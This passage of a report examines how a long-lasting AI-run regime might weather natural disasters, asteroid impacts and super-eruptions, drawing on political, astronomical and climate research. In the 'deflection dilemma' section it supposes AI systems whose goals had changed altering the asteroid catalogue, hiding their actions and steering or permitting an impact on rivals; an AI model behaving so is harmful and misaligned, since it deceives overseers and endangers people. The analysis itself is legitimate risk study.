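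Omelicheva (2011), in *Natural Disasters*, examines more directly whether regimes fall. The study covers outbreaks of civil war, genocide and violent or abrupt regime change between 1955 and 2008. It compares each affected country, two years before the trouble began, with randomly chosen countries in the same region that remained stable. Omelicheva repeated the comparison with three different sets of stable countries to see whether the results held.

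Disasters mostly had no consistent effect on instability across the three data sets. In one set, each additional disaster multiplied the odds of instability two years later by 1.31, but the effect was not significant in the other two. Earthquakes, floods and storms each had an effect in only one set, and epidemics had no consistent effect. Disasters that killed 1,000 people or more did not significantly raise the risk of instability.

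The type of regime mattered far more than disasters did. It accounted for 31% of the variation in the outcome, while adding disasters raised the total by only one or two percentage points. The odds of instability were about 50 times as high in partial democracies divided into rival factions as in full autocracies, which were the most stable type. Omelicheva concludes that disasters trigger political crises only in states already prone to such crises.

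This agrees with the Chinese evidence that prior troubles matter, but not with the finding that a large shock can topple a government without them. The size of the shocks may explain the difference. No country since 1955 has faced an eruption like those of 1257 or 1815, and most modern disasters strike one region while the rest of the world can still send food and money. After a global catastrophe, every region might run short at once. A study of floods and earthquakes since 1955 is therefore only weakly reassuring about a super-eruption.

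### Disasters that strengthen rulers

A disaster can also help a government tighten its control. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) describes this as a bargain between a government and its citizens. After a storm, the government decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly, and the citizens then decide whether to revolt. They have good reason to revolt if they get no relief, but if they do get it, they prefer to accept the harsher rule. Because the government would rather pay for relief than face a revolt, the paper predicts that the government will both provide relief and become more repressive.

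The researchers tested this prediction on island countries between 1950 and 2020, because a storm can cross most of a small island and affect nearly everyone there. They compared changes in a democracy score, which runs from −10 to 10, on islands with and without storms. After a year with a major storm, the score fell by about 0.69 points, or 3.45% of the scale. When they measured storms by physical strength, the fall was 4.25%. The effect lasted six or seven years.

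Storms had no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where they usually reach only part of the population. They also did not lead to more coups or change the timing of elections. Governments restricted political rights after major storms, and foreign disaster aid probably helped pay for the relief. However, the average change is small, and the data cannot show that citizens knowingly accepted fewer rights in exchange for relief.

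In an extreme case, a hurricane helped the president of the Dominican Republic to destroy the constitutional order under which he had taken office. The storm killed about 2,000 people in Santo Domingo in 1930, less than a month after Rafael Trujillo became president. He organised relief quickly and imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him the power to do whatever the circumstances demanded. By 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground, and his dictatorship lasted until his assassination in 1961.

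A natural disaster can lead to regime change, even without hungry soldiers or a foreign army, if someone gains emergency powers and refuses to give them up. A regime built to enforce a constitution would be exposed to this risk if the constitution allowed exceptions in a crisis.

Earthquakes, by contrast, appear to make countries slightly more democratic. *The Shocking Origins of Political Transitions?* (Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues, 2015) studied 160 countries and found that an earthquake death toll of 1,000 per million people raised a country's democracy score by about 1.2 points, without causing a full change of regime. The paper suggests that survivors blame the government for the deaths. In Mexico, for example, the 1985 earthquakes damaged the legitimacy of a one-party state and helped a multi-party system to emerge. But few earthquakes kill one in every thousand people in a country,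 so the usual effect must be much smaller.

More recent research gives little support to the idea that disasters generally set off popular revolt. *Extreme Weather Events and the Support for Democracy* (Cerkez, 2025) found that extreme weather in developing countries lowered support for democracy. The paper also found tentative evidence that people whose support fell took part in fewer demonstrations. Such people might be easier for an autocrat to rule after a disaster.

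Governments also differ in how hard they try to buy support after a disaster. *When Nature Strikes*, a study of 166 countries between 1960 and 2018, found that public spending rose after severe disasters in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. It did not rise significantly in democracies or full autocracies. The result for autocracies fits the theory that a ruler who depends on only a few supporters gains little by spending on everyone else.

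### Smallpox and the fall of the Aztec state

Epidemics can kill a far larger share of a population than storms or earthquakes, but even very high death tolls do not necessarily end a regime. The fall of the Aztec state is the best-known case of an epidemic combined with a conquest. Hernán Cortés and his Spanish soldiers entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1519, and the Aztecs drove them out with heavy losses in mid-1520. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, who had held power for less than three months.

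The Aztec government survived this. It chose another ruler, Cuauhtémoc, and continued to command an army. In the spring of 1521 Cortés returned with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, surrounded the city and cut off its food and fresh water. Tenochtitlan held out for more than two months before it fell in August.

Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, suffered from the same epidemic and lost one of its leading rulers. But it was on the winning side, and its nobles kept running their own local government under Spanish rule for generations. The different fates of the two states suggest that the conquest decided which government fell. Smallpox made the conquest easier because most of the Spaniards were probably immune from childhood infections, while the defenders were not. Historians still disagree about whether Cortés could have won without the epidemic.

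The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, including huge numbers in England and France, which were at war with each other. Both monarchies survived and resumed the war within a few years. The disease had struck both sides, and neither had gained enough of an advantage to destroy the other.

### Which links AI could remove

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, hunger and unpaid wages would no longer turn a regime's forces against it. The theory of essential supporters also suggests that a shortage of money would not weaken the loyalty of AI systems that reliably served the regime's goals. Unlike human supporters, they would have no reason to compare a ruler's rewards with a rival's offer.

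Other links would remain. A government needs money partly to buy fuel, food and equipment, and a robot police force is useless without electricity or spare parts. The regime would also still face foreign rivals unless it already ruled the world. The table's entries are inferences from the human cases about a regime whose AI systems are loyal.

| Link in the chain | What it depended on in the past | Could loyal AI cut it? |
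|---|---|---|
| Famine weakens the army and the administration | Soldiers and officials who need food | Yes |
| Lost taxes leave the government unable to act | Taxpayers and tax collectors | Partly: wages disappear, but the need for energy and materials does not |
| Unpaid troops mutiny or desert | Human soldiers | Yes |
| Officers or officials back a rival | Supporters who can change sides | Yes, for human supporters |
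| Survivors protest or revolt | A discontented population | No, though AI police could make success less likely |
| Damage disrupts policing and communications | Equipment and power | No |
| A rival invades | A foreign power that suffered less | No |
| Emergency powers become permanent | Someone with the authority to suspend the rules | No, if any person or AI system has that authority |

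## Finding and deflecting asteroids and comets

Asteroid impacts are the most preventable of the natural catastrophes a regime would face. Astronomers can sometimes predict an impact decades ahead, when a slight push can make the asteroid miss, whereas no one knows how to stop a giant eruption. The work has six steps: surveying the sky, calculating each asteroid's orbit, estimating the time left before impact, choosing a method, deflecting the asteroid and checking its new orbit.

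The defence would not have to be perfect. Even if any impact by an object wider than 1 km would end the regime, a defence that prevented 14 out of every 15 such impacts would give the regime a 90% chance of surviving this threat for a million years.

### Surveys, orbits and warning time

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky repeatedly and look for points of light that move against the stars. One sighting is not enough to fix an orbit. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as discovered only if the telescope detects it at least twice a night on three nights within 15 days. Software can then project its path forward for years or decades.

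Further observations of an asteroid may raise or lower the estimated odds of an impact, as happened with 2024 YR4 (Todd 2026, *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*). In early 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 climbed to about 3% and then fell almost to zero. Each new observation narrowed the range of possible paths. The odds rose while the Earth was inside that range, because the Earth took up a growing share of it, and fell once the range no longer included the Earth.

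Astronomers know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates that surveys have found about 95% of those wider than 1 km, but only about 40% of those between 140 metres and 1 km. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives lower figures, 88% above 1 km and 38% above 140 metres, while Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World* puts the share of 140-metre asteroids found at just under half. The estimates differ because astronomers must infer how many asteroids they have missed. They also estimate most sizes from brightness, which also depends on how reflective the surface is.

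According to Nugent and colleagues, no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. That assessment holds for roughly a century, because every close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in a predicted orbit. Over millions of years, new asteroids also drift in from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. A regime would therefore have to keep surveying and updating its catalogue for as long as it lasted.

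Two new telescopes should fill many of the present gaps. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile became fully operational in late June 2026, and by early September it had found at least 35,000 new asteroids, 47 of them near-Earth. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that the observatory's ten-year survey will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects, including 91% of those wider than 1 km and 72% of those wider than 140 metres. The 72% figure is uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues cite the same research for a value of about 53%.

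NASA plans to launch the other telescope, NEO Surveyor, in September 2027. In October, NASA (2026) was still building it and announced that the sunshade was ready. The telescope will detect the heat of asteroids, including dark ones that reflect little sunlight, and will look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. It is required to find two thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids at least 140 metres wide, according to *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) estimates that, together with other surveys, it should raise the known share of all near-Earth asteroids above that size to about 76% within five years.

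In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of these objects by 2020. NASA missed that target, and Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, a non-profit, told ABC News that the main reason was a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes (*Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress*, 2026).

Even a good survey may find an asteroid too late. Cheng and colleagues took realistic asteroid orbits and shifted their timing so that the asteroids would hit the Earth during the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey. Of 59 simulated impactors wider than 140 metres, Rubin found 47 before they hit, but only 23 more than a year ahead. It found about a tenth of the impactors between 10 and 20 metres wide, typically 12 days before impact. The simulation left out all other telescopes and existing catalogues, so it understates what a regime with centuries of observations could do.

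Rubin photographed about ten of the twelve large impactors that it missed, but not often enough for the software to link the sightings into an orbit. AI systems that could link sparser sightings, or choose better times to look, might find more asteroids without a larger telescope.

Astronomers already use machine learning to sort asteroid candidates. In 2021 Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau described a neural network that separates real asteroids from camera faults in images from ATLAS, a NASA-funded group of survey telescopes. It recognised 99.6% of real asteroids and cut the number of candidates astronomers had to check by 90%. This saves labour and speeds up reports but does not help the telescopes see fainter objects. Kruk and colleagues (2022) used a trained algorithm and volunteers to find 1,701 asteroid trails in old Hubble Space Telescope images, about 1,000 of which matched no known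 asteroid. Most were probably in the main belt and no danger to the Earth.

### What DART and Hera have shown

The only deflection method that anyone has tested on an asteroid is the kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that rams its target. The change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = βmU/M

where m is the mass of the spacecraft, U is its speed relative to the asteroid, M is the asteroid's mass and β measures the extra push from rock that the crash throws off. If the spacecraft simply buried itself, β would be 1. But the impact blasts rock backwards, which drives the asteroid forwards in the way that exhaust drives a rocket. A β of 3 means that the asteroid received three times the momentum that the spacecraft brought.

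NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) gives the collision speed as 6.14 km per second. NASA had aimed to shorten Dimorphos's orbit, which took nearly 12 hours, by at least 73 seconds. *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026) reports that the impact shortened it by 33 minutes.

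DART's impact changed Dimorphos's speed along its orbit by 2.7 mm per second. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) uses that figure to work back to the asteroid's mass, the main unknown in calculating β, the ratio of the momentum the asteroid gained to the momentum the spacecraft carried. For a plausible range of densities, *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts β between 2.2 and 4.9. Without the extra push from ejected debris, the same spacecraft would have changed the speed by only 0.6 to 1.2 mm per second.

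DART also pushed Dimorphos partly in unplanned directions. Boulders flying off the surface could have tilted its orbit by about 0.85 degrees, according to *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025). Such errors are tolerable if an asteroid only needs to miss Earth, but they would matter to anyone trying to steer one precisely.

Hera, a European Space Agency spacecraft, reached the two asteroids in late 2026 to inspect the damage. The side of Dimorphos that DART struck is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, while boulders elsewhere appear not to have moved. Some simulations in 2024 had suggested that the impact might reshape Dimorphos without leaving a distinct crater. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide orbit the pair. Hera was due to move closer in December. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing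 Mission* reports that it was also due to release two small satellites in January 2027 to study the interior of Dimorphos and the surrounding dust. Hera should also measure Dimorphos's mass, which would narrow the range for β.

DART is strong evidence that a spacecraft impact can deflect an asteroid like Dimorphos, a loose pile of rubble with very weak gravity, but much weaker evidence that it would work on solid rock or on bodies a thousand times as heavy.

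### Why early warning and size matter so much

A small push can be enough to deflect an asteroid because its effect grows over time. If an asteroid speeds up slightly along its orbit, the orbit becomes longer and takes more time, so with each lap the asteroid arrives later at the point where it would have hit Earth. For a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed v by Δv increases the time per lap by a fraction of about 3Δv/v. After a time t, the asteroid is a distance of about 3Δv × t behind where it would have been.

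To shift an asteroid by 12,700 km, the width of the Earth, a regime would have to change the asteroid's speed by 12,700 km divided by 3t. The table gives the results, along with the spacecraft mass needed for two asteroids with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre, assuming DART's collision speed and a β of 3.

| Time from push to impact | Speed change needed | Spacecraft mass, 200 m asteroid | Spacecraft mass, 10 km asteroid |
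|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 134 mm/s | 61 tonnes | 7.6 million tonnes |
| 10 years | 13 mm/s | 6.1 tonnes | 760,000 tonnes |
| 50 years | 2.7 mm/s | 1.2 tonnes | 150,000 tonnes |
| 100 years | 1.3 mm/s | 0.6 tonnes | 76,000 tonnes |

DART weighed about 0.6 tonnes when it hit, so one spacecraft like it could deflect a 200-metre asteroid a century before the asteroid was due to hit the Earth. With ten years left, deflecting it would take about ten such spacecraft. The one-year figures are rough because the asteroid may not complete an orbit in that time. The push needed with one year left might also break the asteroid apart, since loose rock escapes the gravity of a 200-metre body at about 110 mm per second. Large fragments could still hit the Earth.

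The 10 km asteroid needs the same change in speed as the 200 m one but is 50 times as wide, and so 125,000 times as heavy. Even with a century's warning, the spacecraft would have to weigh about 180 times as much as the International Space Station.

For large asteroids, or ones found late, the usual proposal is a nuclear explosion close to the surface. Its radiation would vaporise a thin layer of rock, which would shoot off and push the asteroid the other way. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council judged this the only practical option at the time for objects wider than 1 km. No one has tried it in space. A small asteroid may arrive within weeks of its discovery. A government would have to evacuate the area, while an AI-run regime with many sites could move as many machines as possible and accept losing the rest.

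After pushing an asteroid, the defenders need to measure its new orbit, preferably from a spacecraft flying alongside. An asteroid that misses the Earth may pass through a keyhole, a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would bend its path so that it hits the Earth years later. The defenders could steer it away from the keyhole with a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid for months or years and slowly pulls it with its gravity.

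### Comets and other gaps in the defence

Long-period comets are the most serious gap. They fall towards the Sun from the far edge of the solar system, many of them for the first time in recorded history, so astronomers cannot catalogue them in advance. Astronomers usually notice them only once sunlight has warmed them enough to release gas and dust. They discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and in October 2014 it passed Mars at about a third of the distance between the Earth and the Moon. If it had been heading for the Earth, humanity would have had 21 months to respond.

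A comet on its first approach won't complete more orbits before impact, so the effect of a small push can't build up over them. The push shifts the comet by roughly its change in speed multiplied by the time left (Δv × t). To move the comet by the Earth's width in six months, a regime would have to change its speed by 0.8 metres per second. For a 1 km comet with a density of 600 kg per cubic metre, that would take a spacecraft of about 1,700 tonnes, even at a collision speed of 50 km per second, and the comet would probably break up instead of moving as one piece. A nuclear device might work better, but only if the regime kept one ready with a rocket to carry it.

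Comets probably cause only a small share of large impacts, but they could still matter. If they added 5% to the expected number of kilometre-sized impacts, the defence might fail to stop about 0.08 impacts on average in a million years. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, a regime must keep the average number of fatal events to 0.105, and these impacts would account for most of that if they were fatal. Whether they were would depend mainly on how well the regime could cope with the dust and darkness that followed. Telescopes like Rubin may give longer warning of comets. Astronomers announced comet Bernardinelli–Bernstein in 2021, ten years before its closest approach to the Sun, but it is more than 100 km wide and so unusually easy to see.

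Asteroids wider than 10 km would be harder to deflect, but they are less of a worry over this period because they are so rare. An object of that size on an orbit near the Earth's is also easy to detect.

### Keeping watch for a million years

A regime might wait hundreds of thousands of years before it had to deflect a 1 km asteroid. Human institutions have let the work of finding and tracking asteroids lapse within decades. The survey that discovered comet Siding Spring was the only professional search for dangerous asteroids in the southern hemisphere, and it closed a few months after the discovery, when its funding ended. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, whose radar measured asteroid orbits very precisely, collapsed in 2020 after 57 years of operation.

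Watching for asteroids is easier to keep up than the ability to deflect them, because watching gives constant feedback. Astronomers can compare their predictions with new sightings every night, and small asteroids hit the atmosphere often enough to reveal what the survey is missing. The regime would seldom learn whether its interceptors worked, because it might have to deflect an asteroid wider than 140 metres only about once every 20,000 years. A stored spacecraft would fail much sooner than that as its seals, fuel and electronics aged. If the regime replaced each interceptor every 50 years, it would build 20,000 generations of them in a million years and use very few.

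The regime could instead wait until it found a threat and then build what it needed. With decades of warning, this would be cheaper and probably safer, but it would require a working space industry. A regime that had halted growth and new technology to protect its goals, as Forethought suggests it could, might have no other reason to keep one. It could practise on harmless asteroids to test whether its factories, rockets and software still worked together.

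AI operators would avoid some common causes of human neglect, since they wouldn't retire and need not lose interest in a danger that no one alive had seen. Besides regular resets, Forethought proposes testing AI systems heavily on the situations they meet most often and settling difficult questions by majority vote among systems with different backgrounds. Such testing would not suit asteroid deflection well, because deflection would be one of the rarest situations the regime met. Simulations could fill the gap, but only the DART and Hera missions could settle how Dimorphos would respond to a real impact.

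Voting corrects random errors that differ between AI systems, but not a mistake they all share. For example, they might all conclude that a defence unused for 100,000 years was a waste of resources, which could be true under some goals. Engineers also have no experience yet of running spaceflight entirely without people. AstroForge, a mining company, plans a 2027 mission that would be the first to fly without commands from the ground, according to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026).

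Lapses of a few decades in the regime's defence against impacts would hardly matter, but abandoning it for good would. If 1 km impacts were the only hazard, the regime could go undefended for about 66,000 of the million years and still have a 90% chance of avoiding them. If the 10% risk had to be divided equally among five hazards, the limit would fall to about 13,000 years.

### The deflection dilemma

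In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in the journal *Nature* that a defence against asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Anyone able to turn an asteroid away from the Earth could also turn a harmless one towards it. Large natural impacts are so rare, and dangerous people have come to power so often, that misuse might be the greater risk. Sagan and Ostro favoured finding the asteroids first and delaying development of the technology to move them.

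An attacker would have many asteroids to choose from. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle the size of its orbit has 60² = 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. If the Earth's gravity is ignored, about 3,600 asteroids pass closer than the Moon for every one of the same size that hits the Earth. Moving one that would pass at the Moon's distance onto a collision course would take up to about 30 times the push in the table.

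One reply is that hitting the Earth requires much more precision than missing it. A defender can push an asteroid forwards or backwards, and any extra distance helps, whereas an attacker has to bring it to one place at one moment. The uncertainty in β alone would make a kinetic impactor a poor tool for an attack. However, an attacker with decades available could correct the asteroid's path with a gravity tractor, so the reply shows only that an attack would be difficult.

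Critics also point out that an asteroid makes a bad weapon. It would take years to arrive, astronomers elsewhere could watch it change course, and a state with nuclear missiles already has a faster way to destroy its enemies. This argument is persuasive for ordinary wars, but less so for an attacker who wants to cause more destruction than any arsenal could, or to pass the attack off as a natural disaster.

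Others accept that the danger exists and suggest ways to limit it. Governments could wait to build interceptors until they find a real threat, or they could put them under joint control. Joint control raises a problem that the former astronaut Russell Schweickart described in 2004. During a deflection, the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface before leaving the planet, so an attempt that stopped partway could move the disaster from one country to another.

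A regime that already ruled the world would have no foreign enemy, so the danger would come from whoever ran the deflection system. That might be a human ruler, a group of AI systems whose goals had changed, or one side in a split among the regime's own systems. An asteroid attack would be slow, but this would offer little protection if the same AI systems ran the telescopes and the interceptors, because they could alter the catalogue and hide what they were doing. They could also do harm without precise steering, by letting a natural impact happen or by stopping a deflection when the predicted impact point had reached a rival's territory.

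Insiders who already commanded the regime's robots and weapons would have little need for an asteroid. An asteroid would be more useful to a group that controlled equipment in space but not the forces on the ground, especially if the group could survive off Earth.

The regime would have to make misuse extremely rare for the defence to be worth having. Kilometre-sized objects naturally hit Earth about once every 640,000 years. If insiders had more than a 1 in 640,000 chance each year of causing such an impact, the system would cause more of these impacts than it prevented. Even 10,000 years without an incident would be far too short to show that the risk was that low.

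The regime could reduce the risk by giving the telescopes and the interceptors to separate groups of AI systems, and by building interceptors only after several independent observatories had confirmed a threat. The delay from these precautions would matter little for an asteroid due in 50 years, but it could leave too little time to build and launch an interceptor against a comet due in 18 months.

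## Outlasting giant eruptions and changes of climate

Nobody can yet stop a giant eruption or an ice age, so a regime would have to live through them. In a million years it could expect about 59 super-eruptions and ten ice ages. An eruption or an impact does most of its damage within about ten years, and a prepared regime could survive that on stockpiles. Ice ages and flood basalts last far longer than any stockpile, so a regime could survive them only by adapting.

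### How a super-eruption cools the planet

A magnitude 8 eruption cools the planet mainly through sulphur rather than ash. The eruption lifts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, where no rain can wash it out. Within weeks the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, called sulphate particles, and winds spread them around the globe. The droplets cool the surface by reflecting some sunlight back into space, though they also absorb some of the heat rising from the ground, which offsets part of the cooling. They collide, grow heavier and sink, and most are gone within a few years.

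The amount of cooling depends heavily on the size of the droplets. Large droplets reflect less sunlight for their mass than small ones, but absorb heat almost as well. At a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) the two effects cancel out, according to McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* Bigger eruptions make bigger droplets, which they describe with the formula

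R = 0.55 × (M/18)ᵏ

where R is the droplets' typical radius in micrometres and M is the mass of sulphur dioxide in millions of tonnes. The numbers 0.55 and 18 come from the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. If all the extra sulphur formed new droplets of the same size, k would be 0. If it all settled on the same number of droplets, each droplet's volume would grow in proportion to M and its radius in proportion to the cube root of M, so k would be 1/3.

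Many simulations of the Toba eruption assume that it released 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. For that amount, the formula gives a droplet radius of 0.55 micrometres if k is 0 and 2.6 micrometres if k is 1/3. In the climate model that McGraw and colleagues used, radii in this range produce anything from about 11 °C of cooling to about 2 °C of warming. Nobody has measured the droplets from any eruption that released more sulphur than Pinatubo. Simulations that calculate how the droplets grow also give different results, with peak radii for Toba between 0.75 and 1.87 micrometres.

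McGraw and colleagues tried to narrow the range with tree rings, which record how cold the summers were after Samalas erupted in Indonesia in 1257. They simulated that eruption with four droplet sizes, and the two largest matched the tree rings best. Extrapolating from this, they conclude that no eruption is likely to cool the planet by more than 1.5 °C, however much sulphur it releases. This is a long extrapolation, because Samalas released only about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide.

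In another model, cooling rises in direct proportion to the amount of sulphur released. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) point out that that model covered eruptions of up to 40 million tonnes of sulphur, whereas McGraw and colleagues found that cooling levels off somewhere between 50 and 150 million tonnes. Both results may therefore be right.

### What past eruptions did to the climate

Ice cores and lake beds give an independent check on the models. The table gives the weight of the sulphur alone, which is half the weight of the sulphur dioxide.

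| Eruption | Date | Sulphur (million tonnes) | Evidence of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo | 1991 | 9 | about 0.3 °C, measured |
| Samalas | 1257 | about 60 | mostly under 1 °C in northern summers, from tree rings |
| Ōruanui, New Zealand | 25,300 years ago | 114 | up to 3 °C, from a climate model |
| Toba, Indonesia | 74,000 years ago | about 200 | about 0.5 °C in East Africa, from lake mud |
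| Los Chocoyos, Guatemala | 79,500 years ago | 226 | no cold period lasting a thousand years, from ice cores |

The Ōruanui figures come from Mattin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Physical and glaciochemical signals of the ~25.3 ka Ōruanui supereruption*. They estimated the sulphur from Antarctic ice and fed it into a climate model, in which the extra particles lasted four to five years. Their 3 °C of cooling is twice the limit that McGraw and colleagues propose. Climate models may exaggerate the cooling, however. In *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, McGraw and Polvani (2025) found that one model produces more than 5 °C of summer cooling over northern land after Samalas, several times what the tree rings show.

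The newest evidence on Toba comes from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark and a light layer of mud form on the lake bed each year, and the light layer is thicker when cool, dry weather mixes the water deeply and feeds algae. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found one thick light layer just above the Toba ash and signs that the lake had recovered within two years. Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and left a different kind of sediment. Because the Toba signal was much weaker, they estimated the cooling at about 0.5 °C and certainly below 1 °C.

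A lake near the equator cannot show what happened farther north. Simulations in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption* (Black, Lamarque and colleagues, 2021) showed a strong effect on climate in Europe, North America and central Asia but a weak one in the Southern Hemisphere. Park and colleagues found that Toba erupted during the northern winter, when winds would have carried more particles north. Researchers found signs of several hotter and drier years at a site in India, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Study Challenges ‘Volcanic Winter’ Theory After Ancient Toba Eruption* (2025).

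Some archaeologists still suspect a disaster. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) reports a gap in human occupation of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba could have caused it. But a gap of 20,000 years is weak evidence about an eruption whose particles stayed in the atmosphere for a few years. The most alarming simulations of Toba also assume about five times as much sulphur as estimates from ice cores, although no one has found Toba's ash in the ice to confirm which layer of sulphur came from the eruption.

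A short eruption could still have lasting effects if the first cold years let sea ice spread or weakened ocean currents. Innes, Hutchison and colleagues found no long cold spell after one of the largest sulphur releases in the ice record (*Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact*, 2025). But *Evidence for volcanic forcing of Holocene cold events* (2026) reports that more than 80% of glacier advances in the past 12,000 years began close in time to a large northern eruption, within dating error. These errors are often wide, but the match was closer than chance would explain. A regime would be wise to plan for 1 to 3 °C of cooling for about five years, with some risk of a much longer cold period in the north.

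### Dust and soot after a large impact

A large impact can darken the sky far more than an eruption, because it adds rock dust and soot to the sulphur. The collision pulverises rock and throws it above the atmosphere. The debris heats the air as it falls back, which may set forests alight. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it rises above the reach of rain.

In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues simulated the impact that killed the dinosaurs. In their simulation, fine dust stayed in the air for up to 15 years, the surface cooled by as much as 15 °C, and plants could not photosynthesise for almost two years. Smaller impacts have much milder effects. Lan Dai and Axel Timmermann simulated the impact of a 500-metre asteroid in 2025, and in their worst case the planet cooled by about 4 °C and rainfall fell by 15%. A regime should expect a 1 km asteroid to hit once or twice in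 a million years, and the effects would probably fall between these two cases.

### Running machines without the Sun

Forethought's proposal to run machines on nuclear power or stored energy assumes several years of darkness, which is too pessimistic for a super-eruption. Mattin and colleagues estimate that Ōruanui reduced the Earth's energy supply by 8.6 watts per square metre in the worst month, compared with the roughly 240 watts the planet absorbs from the Sun. The loss of sunlight was somewhat larger, because the particles also trapped heat, but solar panels would have kept most of their output. After an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, panels would be useless for a year or more.

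A modest site might draw 10 megawatts, with 6 going to computers and the rest to robots, workshops and pumps. Over five fully dark years, it would use about 438,000 megawatt-hours (10 megawatts × 43,800 hours). Finnveden and colleagues estimate that a server with eight AI chips from 2022 probably matches or exceeds a human brain in raw computing speed. Such a server needs about 8 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site could run 750 of them, and newer chips would do much better.

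| Energy store | Amount for five years | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | 1.2 tonnes of enriched uranium | The reactor needs constant cooling and skilled repair |
| Diesel | 110 million litres | It goes stale, so the regime must keep replacing it |
| Batteries | 3 million tonnes | They slowly lose charge and wear out |

These figures assume a reactor that gets 45 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel and turns a third of that heat into electricity, a diesel generator that is 40% efficient, and batteries that hold 150 watt-hours per kilogram. The diesel would fit in one very large oil tank. Of Forethought's three options, only stored electrical energy fails, because batteries are impractical at this scale.

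Cooling is harder to arrange. The reactor would produce 30 megawatts of heat, and all of it would have to leave the site, including the part used by the computers as electricity. Removing it by evaporation would take about 1,100 tonnes of water a day. Cold air would help, and fans could replace much of the water, but ash can clog both fans and water intakes.

An eruption would damage machines directly mainly through ash. Near the volcano, ash would bury a site. Farther away, 20 cm of wet ash would put more than 200 kg on every square metre of roof. Wet ash also conducts electricity and can short-circuit power lines, while dry ash blocks air filters and grinds down moving parts. The damage fades with distance, and Toba left a layer only 0.3 mm thick at Lake Chala, almost 7,000 km away. A site with sealed buildings and buried cables could cope with a thin fall, and a regime with sites on several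 continents would lose only some of them.

Ash would also cut off air deliveries, because it melts inside jet engines. In 2010 a fairly small eruption in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. A site that stored its own spare parts could wait out a much longer interruption. If 5% of its servers failed each year, it would need fewer than 200 replacements in five years. New chips would be harder to get, since chipmakers today depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, but a site that had filled its stores beforehand would not need any during the dark years.

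Forethought's claim therefore holds for a site that has prepared. The regime would have to keep its fuel usable and its reactors working through the quiet periods between giant eruptions, which average 17,000 years. If it let its stores run down after a few thousand years without an eruption, it would have no time to refill them once the sky darkened.

### Feeding a population in the dark

A regime whose goals require keeping people alive faces a much larger task. Feeding one person for five years takes about 1.1 tonnes of grain. For eight billion people, that is nearly nine billion tonnes, about three times the world's annual cereal harvest.

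The regime could also make food without sunlight, but this would take a lot of energy. A person's diet supplies about 100 watts. Crops under electric lamps turn only 1 to 2% of the electricity into food, so each person would need 5 to 10 kilowatts. Certain bacteria that feed on hydrogen are more efficient and might need about 1 kilowatt per person. At that rate, feeding eight billion people would take more than twice the world's present electricity supply. The 10 megawatts that run the modest site would feed about 10,000 people.

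Factories that already process plants offer a cheaper way to make food. A paper mill already breaks down wood and, with some new equipment, could turn the fibre into sugar. Breweries have tanks in which microbes could make protein. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 works on surviving global catastrophes, lists such conversions among the advantages of places with a large industrial base. It also finds that no place is safe from every kind of catastrophe. Australia did best across the range of disasters, but even it would depend on trade.

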